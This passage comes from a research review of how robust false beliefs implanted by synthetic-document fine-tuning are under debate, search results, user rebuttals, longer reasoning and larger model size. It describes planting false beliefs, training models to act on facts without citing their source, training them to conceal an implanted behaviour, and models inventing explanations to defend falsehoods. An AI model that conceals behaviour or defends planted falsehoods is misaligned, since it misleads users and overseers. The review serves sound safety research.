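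The Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues published makes this result look less impressive. The opponent argued that a four-point margin was too narrow to justify changing the law so quickly, and that a six-week ban didn't fit with a promise of "reasonable restrictions". But the opponent never told the model that voters had rejected the amendment. A referendum can pass by four points, so the model had little reason to change its answer. The model conceded many of the criticisms but kept treating the amendment as having passed.

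The universe context is written to be coherent, so an opponent that looks for contradictions inside the false account attacks it at its strongest point. A harder test would have the opponent state the real result and say where to check it.

The scoring may also understate the effect, because the researchers discard ambiguous answers. If a debate left a model unsure, its ambiguous answers would not lower the score.

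In a related test that did use outside knowledge, researchers found real facts that conflicted with each implanted claim and pointed out the conflict to the model. The models still didn't give up their beliefs. They often replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding, a vague answer that let them keep both the real fact and the false claim.

### Could the model be playing a role?

A model that keeps asserting an implanted belief despite contradicting documents, evidence and arguments might only be pretending to believe it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises two concerns about beliefs implanted with synthetic documents: that the model may be pretending in this way, and that it may hold the beliefs only in some contexts.

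Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that models trained on documents asserting a false claim are not just role-playing belief in it. They wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm, and compared the trained models with an unmodified model told to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model did well on ordinary tests of belief. But when harm was at stake, it gave the false answer much less often than the trained models did for subtle and before-cutoff claims. If the trained models were also pretending, we would expect them to drop the claim in the same scenarios.

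Adding up to ten unrelated questions and provocative remarks around the main question, a common way to defeat shallow fine-tuning, didn't lower belief either. The implanted answer therefore seems to be more than a reflexive response to a direct question.

The concern about context is harder to dismiss, because the gravity model held its belief in some contexts but not others. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mostly on what it is about, and less on how the model acquired it. That fits the results so far, in which the egregious claims were the ones that failed under criticism.

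### A search result with the true account

The most effective challenge was a page of text presented as a web search result. Slocum and colleagues placed the model in a fictional agent setup and asked it an open question about the implanted claim. They then wrote the beginning of its response, in which it used a tool called web_search and received the complete universe context for the true version of events. The model had to continue from there.

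Belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, giving the unmodified model a search result containing the false universe context. It moved strongly towards claims that contradicted its own knowledge, and for most classes of claim it adopted the false account about as often as the implanted model adopted the true one. The fall in belief is therefore not enough to show that the implanted beliefs were shallow.

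The drop is therefore better evidence about how models treat search results than about implanted beliefs. In the log-odds formula, a search result seems to carry a large weight in either direction, enough to override what a model learned in pretraining as well as what it learned from synthetic documents. This is still a problem for a developer who needs the implanted belief to hold, because a model that has read the true account will often give the true answer.

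Slocum and colleagues supplied the same accounts in the system prompt, in user messages of increasing confidence and authority, and as search results. Search results changed the answers most and the system prompt least, though even the system prompt changed them substantially. A full account supplied in any of these ways changed the answers much more than a warning or an argument did.

A full account may work better because it gives the model an answer to adopt, whereas the Kansas debater offered only objections. A full account also matches the implanted one in length and detail, which a real search result often would not. The experiments varied how authoritative the source seemed but always used a complete account, so they don't show what effect a one-line snippet with the right oven temperature would have.

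Text that supports an implanted belief doesn't always strengthen it. When Slocum and colleagues also gave their trained models the persuasive system prompts, belief rose marginally for subtle and before-cutoff claims but fell significantly for egregious ones. They don't explain why. Perhaps an insistent prompt makes the model examine a claim it would otherwise have accepted.

### Telling the model that it is wrong

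Users often contradict a model without offering evidence. Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger tested this kind of pressure in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They aimed to build a single model that would believe any claim placed in a particular tag in its system prompt, so that researchers wouldn't need to train a new model for each claim.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly 1,000 invented facts, putting the relevant fact in a tag before each document. They then made a second version by adding RL that rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. They tested both versions on facts that neither had trained on, and compared them with their 25 single-belief models, one for each test fact.

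In the push-back test, the user first asks whether a false statement is accurate. Whatever the model answers, the user says reliable sources contradict it and asks the model to reconsider. The user then claims to have checked authoritative references that state the opposite, and tells the model to correct itself. The researchers ran eight such conversations for each of the 25 facts. A belief counted as held only if the model asserted it at the start and still asserted it after both rebuttals.

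The single-belief models kept the implanted belief most often. The researchers compared the other three models in a larger run with 80 facts and four conversations per fact.

| Model | Conversations in which the false belief held |
|---|---|
| Unmodified Qwen3-8B with the fact in the tag | 0.6% |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | 47% |
| The same, with RL added | 55% |

These figures count a conversation as a failure whether the model never accepted the statement or accepted it and then backed down. So the 47% doesn't mean that the rebuttals changed the model's answer in the other 53% of conversations. The unmodified model probably rejected most of the statements immediately.

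The user's messages also contain nothing a model could check, so it would be right to hold firm against them if the belief were true. To tell whether synthetic documents make a model unusually resistant to rebuttal, we would need to know how often the same two rebuttals make it abandon a true belief.

Another test used questions that mentioned the truth or took it for granted. The single-belief models kept the implanted belief more often than the tag-trained models in every class. Adding RL made the tag-trained model slightly less likely to keep the belief in this test, although it had helped under push-back.

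The replies show how a model can accept a contradicting fact and keep the false belief. One version, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a tag saying that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978. When the user pointed to records of an office in Albuquerque in 1975, the model replied that this was an early operational location, not the founding site. Another version, built on OLMo 2 7B, had a tag saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the user said that Apple's own history gives Cupertino in 1976, the model invented a 2006 rebranding and said it had confused people.

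Such explanations may protect a belief by reducing the weight of the contradicting document in the formula. If the model can explain why the document would exist even if its belief were true, then P(d|A) is nearly as large as P(d|B), and the weight falls towards zero. Synthetic documents may make this easier because they give the model plenty of background for building an explanation.

The researchers also looked for signs of doubt inside the model by translating the activity of its middle layers into words and counting how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the version with RL, facts that produced more of these words were less likely to survive the rebuttals (a rank correlation of −0.37). The version without RL showed no such relation (0.03). A measure like this might eventually predict which implanted beliefs rebuttals will overturn, but so far it has worked in only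 one of the two versions.

### Repeating a document and adopting its claim

When the cake model reads a recipe that gives 350°F, it might report that the page recommends 350°F but still treat 450°F as correct, or it might adopt 350°F as its own answer for the rest of the conversation. A user who asks only what the page recommends would get the same reply in both cases.

The search experiment doesn't clearly separate these. Its judge decides which account an answer fits, and an answer that accurately summarises the search result will fit the true one. Asking the model afterwards to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, without mentioning temperature, would show which temperature it now uses.

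*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* separates belief from following the prompt by counting how often a model names the prompt as its source. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, a version built on the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the tagged fact in about 90% of cases but did so without naming the prompt in at most 20%, so most of what looked like belief was the model following its prompt.

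The format of the text also matters. When the researchers rewrote the tagged facts as news articles or policy documents, Qwen3-8B cited them more often, and the share of answers that used the fact as the model's own knowledge fell from 77% to about 40%. After RL, that share was at least 69% in every format. But the RL directly penalised any mention of the source, so the model may have learned to stop citing the prompt without believing it any more than before.

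### Why the belief returns in the next conversation

Even if the cake model sincerely adopts 350°F after reading a recipe, it will go back to 450°F in the next conversation. A model draws its answer y from a distribution

P(y | x, θ)

where x is everything in its context and θ is its weights. The recipe becomes part of x. Reading it changes the model's activations while it works on that conversation, but θ stays the same. The next conversation starts with a new context x′ that doesn't include the recipe, so the model draws its answer from P(y | x′, θ), exactly as it would have done if it had never read the recipe. It makes no difference how persuasive the recipe was, or whether the model promised to remember it.

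At the learning rate Sutradhar and Roger chose, their model believed a fact when the tag contained it, but believed it no more than before training when the tag was absent. At two higher learning rates, the model asserted false facts even without the tag, presumably because training had begun to store them in the weights.

Some assistants keep notes between conversations. A note that cakes bake at 350°F could carry a correction into later conversations because it is added to their context. If the user deletes the note, the implanted belief returns. The same could happen within one long task if an agent summarizes its earlier work to save space and leaves out the recipe.

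A developer could make the correction last by training the model on the conversation, but training on the true answer alone would be safer. The transcript would probably include the model's original claim about 450°F, and repeating that false claim could strengthen it, as can happen in other corrective training.

### Has anyone tested realistic retrieval?

A brief search found no published experiment that gave a model with an implanted belief a working search tool. In the test by Slocum and colleagues, the researchers wrote both the search and its result, so the model didn't decide whether to search, choose the search terms or pick among conflicting pages. Each of these steps could protect or undermine the belief.

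A model that is confident about baking temperatures may never search for them. If it does search, its query might be how long to bake a cake at 450°F, and the results might be pages that seem to be written as if that temperature were correct. Real search results would also be mixed. When the models that Xie and colleagues tested were given evidence for both sides, they favoured the evidence that agreed with their memory. In the cake model, the implanted claim might now serve as that memory.

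Real searches, however, can return many pages that agree. In the illustration above, one short recipe left the strong belief in place. A second, independent recipe would add another 2.94 to the log-odds and bring the probability of 350°F to 88%. Pages copied from one another would add less.

Access to a search tool could change which kinds of implanted claim last longest. Claims about events after the training cutoff are easy to implant, but recent events are what people most often expect an assistant to look up, and a few news reports would contradict the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS. Very few pages discuss whether Roman concrete absorbs methane, so a subtle technical claim like this might survive because a search returns nothing about it. These are guesses, but an experiment could test them by giving the implanted model and an unmodified one the same search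 tool and recording how often each searches, what it searches for and how it answers afterwards.

Until then, Slocum and colleagues advise keeping a model with an implanted belief away from detailed contradicting evidence, especially when it works as an autonomous agent. That is difficult if the implant is meant to hide hazardous knowledge. A model with false beliefs about a dangerous procedure could still follow correct instructions from a web page, even if it didn't believe them.

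## Does longer reasoning lead a model to reject an implanted falsehood?

Some of the evidence against an implanted belief is in the model's own weights, so it remains even if the model is kept away from contradicting documents. The cake model was trained on many recipes that use 350°F, and it probably also learned what a very hot oven does to sugar. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. In that trace, it can recall such information and compare it with the implanted claim.

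### Why longer thought might expose the falsehood

A false claim usually conflicts with other things the model knows. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, planets couldn't keep stable orbits. A model that answers immediately may state the inverse cube law, while one that reasons for longer has more chances to think about orbits and find the conflict.

Reasoning also helps a model recall facts it can't produce directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions that needed no deduction, with reasoning on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. On one question set, reasoning in some cases nearly doubled this rate for Qwen3-32B.

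Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one test rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Most of the benefit came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning, which made the answer easier to retrieve.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't state directly, and only 5–15% of those they hadn't encoded. Research on edited models suggests that an overwritten fact often survives in the weights, so reasoning might also recover the true baking temperature.

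### Why it might not

The model generates every step of the trace with the same altered weights that produced the false belief. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes how this could lock a model into its first guess. Given a question q, the model with weights θ draws an initial hypothesis h₀ and then writes each part of its reasoning R with that hypothesis in view:

h₀ ~ P_θ(· | q), then R_t ~ P_θ(· | q, h₀, R₁, …, R_{t−1})

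The model becomes more likely to write text that agrees with its first guess, h₀, and less likely to write text that contradicts it. If the implant makes 450°F the first guess, the model will tend to defend 450°F in its reasoning. In this idealised account, the model is unlikely to change its mind, but it still can.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, make a more general argument. Without outside sources, a trace depends only on the question and the weights, so it can't contain more information about the correct answer A than the weights do. In terms of mutual information, for a given question,

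I(R, A) ≤ I(θ, A)

They apply this to arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which a model can't work out from general patterns. Among implanted beliefs, the limit matters most for claims about events after the training cutoff, where a model could come to doubt the claim by reasoning but couldn't work out the truth. It matters much less for the law of gravity, because the model has learned plenty of physics from which the true law follows.

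The related facts that help recall could also support the falsehood. Synthetic documents give a model many invented facts that agree with each other, including reasons why the claim is supposedly true and what follows from it. A model that recalls facts about baking as it reasons will recall some of these too. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning traces containing invented intermediate facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

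### The experiment on Qwen3-32B

Slocum and colleagues tested this directly by implanting six false claims in Qwen3-32B, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes. They asked the model open-ended questions about the claims and used four methods to make it reason for longer.

| Method | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Numbered steps | The prompt asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thinking |
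| Depth of analysis | The prompt asked for increasingly long and rigorous reasoning from first principles |
| Simulated time | The prompt asked the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day |
| Forced budget | The researchers cut off traces that were too long, and blocked the marker that ends the reasoning when a trace was too short |

Only the last method sets the length of the reasoning exactly. An instruction to simulate a working day of thinking, for instance, works only if it leads the model to write more.

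Every prompt also told the model to think critically about the question, the reliability of its knowledge and possible contradictions with other facts. The experiment therefore measured the effect of more reasoning in a model already told to think critically.

None of the four methods consistently reduced belief, and the length of the reasoning had a negligible relationship with the belief rate. Belief showed no clear decline in any of the three classes of claim, including the egregious ones. More reasoning was also largely ineffective in the harder side-by-side test, even though that test shows the model the true account.

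Another of their comparisons weakly suggests that reasoning may even strengthen an implanted belief. On this side-by-side test and on two-option multiple choice, they report that belief was about 20% lower in Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched off than in Llama 3 70B, the model they developed their method on. They report the same drop for Gemma models but mention no drop for Qwen 3 with reasoning on.

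### How often the model changes its mind

A belief rate could remain stable even if the model often changed its answer while reasoning, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Slocum and colleagues therefore counted how often the model began a reasoning trace with the false account and later switched to the true one, and how often it did the reverse.

Switches in either direction occurred in 10% of cases or fewer. When the model did switch, it usually moved from the false account to the true one if the implanted claim was egregiously false, and from the true account back to the false one if the claim was more plausible.

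If these rates are shares of all traces, they limit how far reasoning could have changed the result. Suppose that 90 of 100 traces begin with the implanted claim. If 10 of them switch to the truth and none switches back, 80 still end with the false answer. Those 10 corrections would help a developer trying to remove the belief, but most traces would keep the falsehood.

The direction of the switches would make sense if reasoning mostly retrieves related facts, because the model has far more facts that count against an egregious claim than against one about a vote in Kansas. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

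A model can recall the truth while reasoning and still settle on the implanted falsehood, as the cake claim shows. In the trace Slocum and colleagues published, Qwen's reasoning compares 350°F with 450°F and acknowledges that 350°F is common advice, but still concludes that 450°F is best. The implant had therefore outweighed the true temperature without erasing it. Treating 350°F as mere advice also explains why so many recipes use it, without contradicting the 450°F answer.

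Counting switches in the text can miss changes that the model doesn't write down. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) studied nine open models and found that they often settled on an answer at a different point from where it appeared in the trace. In most of these mismatches, the model had already settled and kept writing. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that even when a model gives opposite answers to the same question, its written reasoning usually stays much the same.

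A more sensitive method is to stop the trace at each step and ask for an answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines π_t as the probability that the answer given at step t is correct, and the drift as the change that one more step is expected to bring:

b_t = E[π_{t+1} − π_t | F_t]

Here F_t is everything the model has written up to step t. For the cake model, a positive drift would mean that continued reasoning was moving it towards 350°F, even if it never explicitly rejected the implanted temperature. Measuring the drift would show whether the belief was weakening slowly or not at all, which counting complete switches can't do.

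### Was the reasoning long enough?

Slocum and colleagues tested at most about 1,200 thinking tokens, or roughly 900 words, which is short by current standards. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini used about 3,300 tokens on short factual questions at its highest setting. Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless filler improved one model's recall up to about 2,000 tokens, but more filler than that made recall worse.

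The researchers stopped there because, beyond 1,200 tokens, Qwen mostly repeated itself until it reached the limit, so a larger budget wouldn't have produced more real reasoning. This kind of repetition also occurs without implanted beliefs. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that identify a missing premise early and then get stuck in loops of self-doubt. A fair test of longer reasoning requires a model that can use the extra tokens. Newer models may be much better at this than Qwen3-32B, which dates from 2025.

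The model also had no search engine or other tools, so it could not have looked up the 450°F figure even if it had found it suspicious. None of the six claims was about events after the training cutoff.

The scoring may also have hidden some doubt. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, and longer reasoning can make a model decline to answer instead of correcting itself. Zhao and colleagues found that when more reasoning removed a false answer from Grok-3 mini on one test, the model declined to answer 93% of the time. If the cake model had done the same, the published belief rate would not have shown it.

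Other evidence makes hidden doubt seem less likely, at least in a smaller model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each with one implanted belief, and kept reasoning switched on throughout. The models still asserted their implanted claims. In the readout of each model's middle layers, words of doubt were prominent for false claims it hadn't been trained on, but not for its implanted claim. The experiment shows only that implanted beliefs can survive ordinary amounts of reasoning, because it didn't vary the length of reasoning.

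### Edited facts often fail under reasoning

Reasoning has a different effect on facts that researchers change by editing a few weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. After a single edit, no method that changed the model's weights got it to give the new answer in more than 43% of cases. A method that retrieved the new fact and put it in the prompt reached 85%.

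The edits could make the model produce the intended next word, but it often returned to the old fact as it reasoned. Sometimes it invented a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning coherent. After a long series of edits with AlphaEdit, the reasoning model gave the new answers 46% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

Some of that difference may not come from the model rejecting the new facts. The two models were trained differently, and many editing methods damage a model's ability to reason. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that reason about images, found that several methods, including fine-tuning and LoRA, left the model unable to produce a properly formatted reasoning trace. A wrong answer from such a model may result from this damage rather than from the model recalling the original fact.

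Huang and colleagues also observed some clear rejections. In one case, they told a model that a photograph of a Mexican university's central library showed Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the library in its reasoning trace and rejected the claim. When the new facts came in the prompt, one model used them successfully on rephrased image questions 57% of the time if the image was compatible with them, compared with 11% if the image contradicted them. Because these contradictions came from outside the model, these results don't show that a model can find a flaw in its own beliefs.

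Some edits survive reasoning. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores new facts in a separate memory that the model reads as it writes. With step-by-step reasoning, the model could then use an edited fact to answer questions that took up to four steps, because each step could retrieve the new information again.

These results fit the idea that whether a model rejects the falsehood depends on which facts it recalls while reasoning. An ordinary edit changes one association and leaves related facts unchanged, so a model that reasons about those facts is likely to return to the old answer. Synthetic documents also change many of the related facts. Researchers could test this idea by training one model on only the bare claim, in many wordings, and another on the full false account. If the related facts matter, longer reasoning should weaken the belief more in the first model than in the second.

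### Do reasoning models correct ordinary errors?

If reasoning models rarely reverse themselves on anything, the rarity of switches is weak evidence about implanted beliefs in particular. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. When a model reached an answer and kept reasoning until it answered again, it repeated the earlier answer in more than 90% of cases. It usually replaced a wrong answer with a right one in less than 2% of cases. There was often nothing to correct, because many of the first answers were already right. But the reasoning after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

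*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found a similar pattern. In most traces, the model went from no clear answer to its final answer in a single sentence. Some models reached this point after 13–23% of the trace and others after 43–68%, and the later text had little effect on the answer. By this standard, it isn't unusual for Qwen to keep an implanted belief.

Factual questions are a closer comparison to implanted falsehoods than mathematics is. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models without tools and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently make them more accurate. It sometimes produced more false answers, mainly because the models attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first suggested that an event had "maybe" happened in 2005, then invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Across a set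 of this model's wrong answers, the final answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort, so at high effort the model spent more of its reasoning defending a mistake it had already made.

Reasoning helps somewhat when a user's question contains a false premise. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models with questions built from about 13,000 claims. The questions ranged from neutral enquiries to demands for an article supporting the claim. The table shows how often models rejected false claims and agreed with true ones.

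| Model | False claims rejected, without → with reasoning | True claims accepted, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55% → 67% | 77% → 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% → 66% | 80% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 70% → 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 74% | 87% → 86% |

Some of the improvement in the Qwen models seems to come from disagreeing more often in general, since they also accepted fewer true claims. Even with reasoning, the models in the full study failed to challenge 26–42% of false claims.

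Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-32B had supported a false claim. The model had expressed doubt in its reasoning in 57% of them. In most of those cases it then made small mistakes while gathering evidence and built on them until it reached a confident but wrong conclusion.

In this experiment the user supplied the false claim, while the model's weights often encoded the truth. With an implanted belief, the weights favour the falsehood. If reasoning leaves about a third of ordinary false premises unchallenged, it is unlikely to reliably expose implanted ones.

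### Robust beliefs or untrained scepticism?

Slocum and colleagues offer two readings of their result. Taken at face value, it suggests that implanted beliefs can withstand large amounts of reasoning. Or models may never have learned to use reasoning to question what they believe. Developers might in future train them to do so to improve their judgement, which could make implanted beliefs much less stable. They add that questioning deeply held factual beliefs may be a niche skill that later training does little to encourage.

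If models seldom revise even their ordinary factual errors, the Qwen result may reflect how developers train reasoning more than how firmly synthetic documents implant a belief. Research on ordinary errors favours this explanation, though it doesn't rule out the other. Reasoning models mostly learn from problems with answers that a program can check. In mathematics, a wrong step often leads to an impossible result, which gives the model a reason to go back, but a wrong belief about history or baking rarely leads to one.

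Researchers could separate the readings by training a model with RL to find false premises in subjects unrelated to the implant, then repeating the experiment with larger token budgets. They would also need to measure how often the model corrects its ordinary false beliefs. If the model learned to correct those beliefs but kept the cake claim, that would be good evidence that the implant itself is robust.

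Researchers should check a model's first answer as well as its last. When Kang and colleagues trained models on reasoning traces that contained more reflection, accuracy rose by about 4 points, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers. Training a model to question its premises might likewise lead it to give the correct temperature, 350°F, from the start, so its reasoning would show no change of answer.

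## Do larger or better-informed models give up implanted beliefs more easily?

Most experiments on implanted beliefs use open models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best models of 2026. A false belief might be harder to implant in a more capable model because the model has learned more facts that conflict with it. The model might also have learned that researchers implant beliefs with synthetic documents, or be able to detect such a document during training. But a larger model usually learns more from the same text, which should make implanting easier.

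### Belief across model sizes

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims, two each from the egregious, subtle and before-cutoff classes, in models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from four open families: Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. They tested Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode on and off. On open questions, belief was close to its ceiling and changed little with size. On two-option multiple choice and the side-by-side comparison of the two accounts, larger models believed the false claims more strongly.

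The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of fine-tuning data. If so, the same documents taught the larger models more, and the result is weak evidence of how critically those models assess claims. To compare durability, a study would first have to make the models believe the claim equally, for instance by giving the larger one fewer documents, and then challenge or retrain them.

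These tests measured belief soon after implanting, with no later training, and the true account appeared only in the side-by-side comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that larger models take up false beliefs at least as readily as smaller ones, but they don't show whether larger models lose those beliefs sooner.

The recipe may also favour Llama 3 70B, because Slocum and colleagues developed it by repeated trials on that model. Llama 3 70B showed the strongest belief of all the open models, but the researchers can't tell whether facts are easier to implant in it or whether they had fitted the recipe to it. The recipe still worked on the other families, apart from the drops already noted for Gemma and Qwen 3.

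The most capable family tested was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. OpenAI didn't offer training on plain documents, so the training data were synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant. The implanted beliefs were strong throughout the series and strongest in the full GPT-4.1. The change of format makes comparison with Llama unreliable but doesn't affect comparison within the series.

Experiments from 2026 extend the range of model sizes tested. The main Qwen model in *Negation Neglect* readily took up false claims. It has 397 billion parameters, although it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

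### Knowing about the technique

Papers about synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) are now on the web, so new models will probably be pretrained on them. Slocum and colleagues simulated this with the post in which Wang and colleagues first described the method, after removing references to the claims used in their tests. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post and then on the false documents. They also put the post in the system prompt of models that already held the false beliefs. In both cases, belief was as strong as it was without the post.

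This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model that has read about SDF still doesn't know which of its own beliefs came from it. The warnings about false fine-tuning also didn't specify which beliefs were false.

A model might give up an implanted belief more easily if it could identify it. Slocum and colleagues told models trained on false claims that they had recently learned some false information, and asked what it might be. One of the claims was that Relyvrio, a drug for the motor neurone disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. One model mentioned Relyvrio as a possible area of error.

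But models named the implanted subject about as often when the researchers said the new information was true. The subject probably came up because training had made the models more likely to mention it, rather than because of self-knowledge. Using the recipe's web pages and masked tag almost removed the effect when the researchers asked only once.

Two other approaches worked better. In one, a second model that didn't know the claim helped the first work out what it might be, over a four-turn conversation. The other was to ask the model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text does, and the model seems to have learned to associate the claim with surprise. A developer could remove this clue by telling the document writer not to present the claim as surprising.

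Finding an implanted belief doesn't necessarily remove it. But these questions are simple enough that a capable model could use them to examine its own beliefs, and singling out a suspect claim would make that claim much easier to check.

### Learning from documents that look synthetic

A model might also resist an implanted belief during training, by learning less from documents it recognises as synthetic. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how much 40 of the training documents looked like a language model had written them. For most claims, it rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning at the top. Training on the synthetic documents still changed the model's beliefs.

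There are two possible explanations for this. The model may not assess realism during training, since it only has to predict the next word. Or it may detect that a document is synthetic, but with little effect on what it learns. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they come from asking the model a question outside training.

After training, models rated the documents about their implanted claim as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, including the Kansas referendum and the drug approval, they rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than a sample of real web pages. This may be because the documents agreed with what the models now believed, or because training had made the style familiar. Either way, a model is a poor judge of data it has already been trained on.

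More capable models seem to be better at recognizing synthetic documents. The editing step in the recipe was partly meant to remove signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. It had little effect on the original Llama model's ratings, but Claude 4 Sonnet rated the edited documents as more obviously synthetic than the unedited ones. If recognizing synthetic documents protected a model from implanted beliefs, Claude would be better protected than Llama, but the researchers didn't train Claude on the documents, so this wasn't tested.

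### The DeepSeek-V4-Flash run

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (October 2026) includes a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers made one version by training the finished model directly on the animal-welfare documents and another by grafting. Both versions took on the behaviour to about the same degree, so neither the model's size nor its earlier RL prevented implanting.

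The same experiment measured damage to beliefs that the documents never mention. A model trained on documents full of invented companies and products starts to treat other invented things as real, which the paper calls reality drift. After direct training, the smaller Qwen3-14B gave a 53% probability that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, is real, up from 3% before. For Harry Potter, the probability rose from 1% to 55%. With grafting instead, the probabilities were 18% and 25%. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found similar damage in Qwen3-8B after training on documents about single false facts.

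Drift makes a high belief rate harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B gave a 95% probability that the entities in its documents existed, but it gave 59% for made-up names it had never seen, up from about 6%. Some of its apparent belief may therefore be a general tendency to rate things as real. The masked tag that Slocum and colleagues recommend cut the 59% to 28%, though it also weakened the trained behaviour.

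A second measure of damage is how consistently the model prefers one thing to another. For each pair of items x and y from a fixed list of 500, the researchers estimated the probability P that the model prefers x, and then averaged

decisiveness = |2P − 1|

A model that chooses at random scores 0 and one that always makes the same choice scores 1. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Before training | After direct training | After grafting | Share lost in direct training |
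|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 | 16% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost much less than the others. The first two rows average over four implanted behaviours, while the last covers only animal welfare. This probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 lost between 17 and 29 points when the researchers added the animal-welfare documents after post-training. However, the DeepSeek result comes from a single training run, and Llama lost as much as the far smaller Qwen. Direct training still caused reality drift in DeepSeek, and grafting avoided only 37% of it, compared with 68% in Qwen and 78% in Llama.

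The researchers later used KTO, a form of preference training, to teach Qwen and Llama to conceal the implanted behaviour in unrelated conversations and under pressure. In the directly trained models, the probability given to the documents' entities went from 95.1% to 96.4% in Qwen and from 94.8% to 94.5% in Llama. The unmodified models gave 25.1% and 38.5%. Relative to those baselines, retention is about 100% at both sizes. Qwen's belief in unrelated made-up names fell from 59% to 47%, so the later training reduced some of its general credulity but not the implanted belief. This was an easy test, since the KTO examples concerned when to show a behaviour, not whether the entities exist.

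### Would better training remove the weakness?

The disclaimer experiments and the realism ratings have made some researchers doubt that SDF will keep working for long. Models evidently learn claims from text even when they would call that text false or synthetic if asked. On this view, SDF works because training doesn't use the model's own judgement of the text. That is strange in an otherwise capable system, and a developer could change it, perhaps unintentionally, while trying to make models learn more sensibly from unreliable text.

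Including many labelled falsehoods in pretraining might teach a model what the labels imply for the claims that follow. Mayne and colleagues tried a small version of this, with mixed or negative results. Greater capability might also be enough by itself. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and it warns that more capable models have stronger prior knowledge and are better at introspection and at noticing conflicts. That warning concerns facts supplied in a prompt, which a model can inspect, so it applies less directly to beliefs in the weights.

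The opposing argument is that training loss falls when a model predicts a document's words better, whether or not the words are true or the model agrees with them. A more intelligent model is better at this prediction, which is consistent with the results by model size. Slocum and colleagues add that models don't question their beliefs by default when they answer, so a more intelligent model needn't believe an implanted claim any less unless later training happens to reward such doubt.

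This reply explains how beliefs are implanted better than it explains what happens to them afterwards. A model can predict a document's words by learning that the claim is true, or by learning only that documents of this kind contain the claim. An unpublished run by a member of the *Negation Neglect* team seems to have produced something like the second outcome. The researcher trained Kimi K2.5, a large open model released in 2026, on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the 2015 film *San Andreas*. The researcher later suspected that the learning rate had been too low, so the belief may have been weak from the start. The claim was also extremely implausible and easy to explain as the plot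 of a disaster film. But the model had clearly learned the content, and it rejected the claim without outside help.

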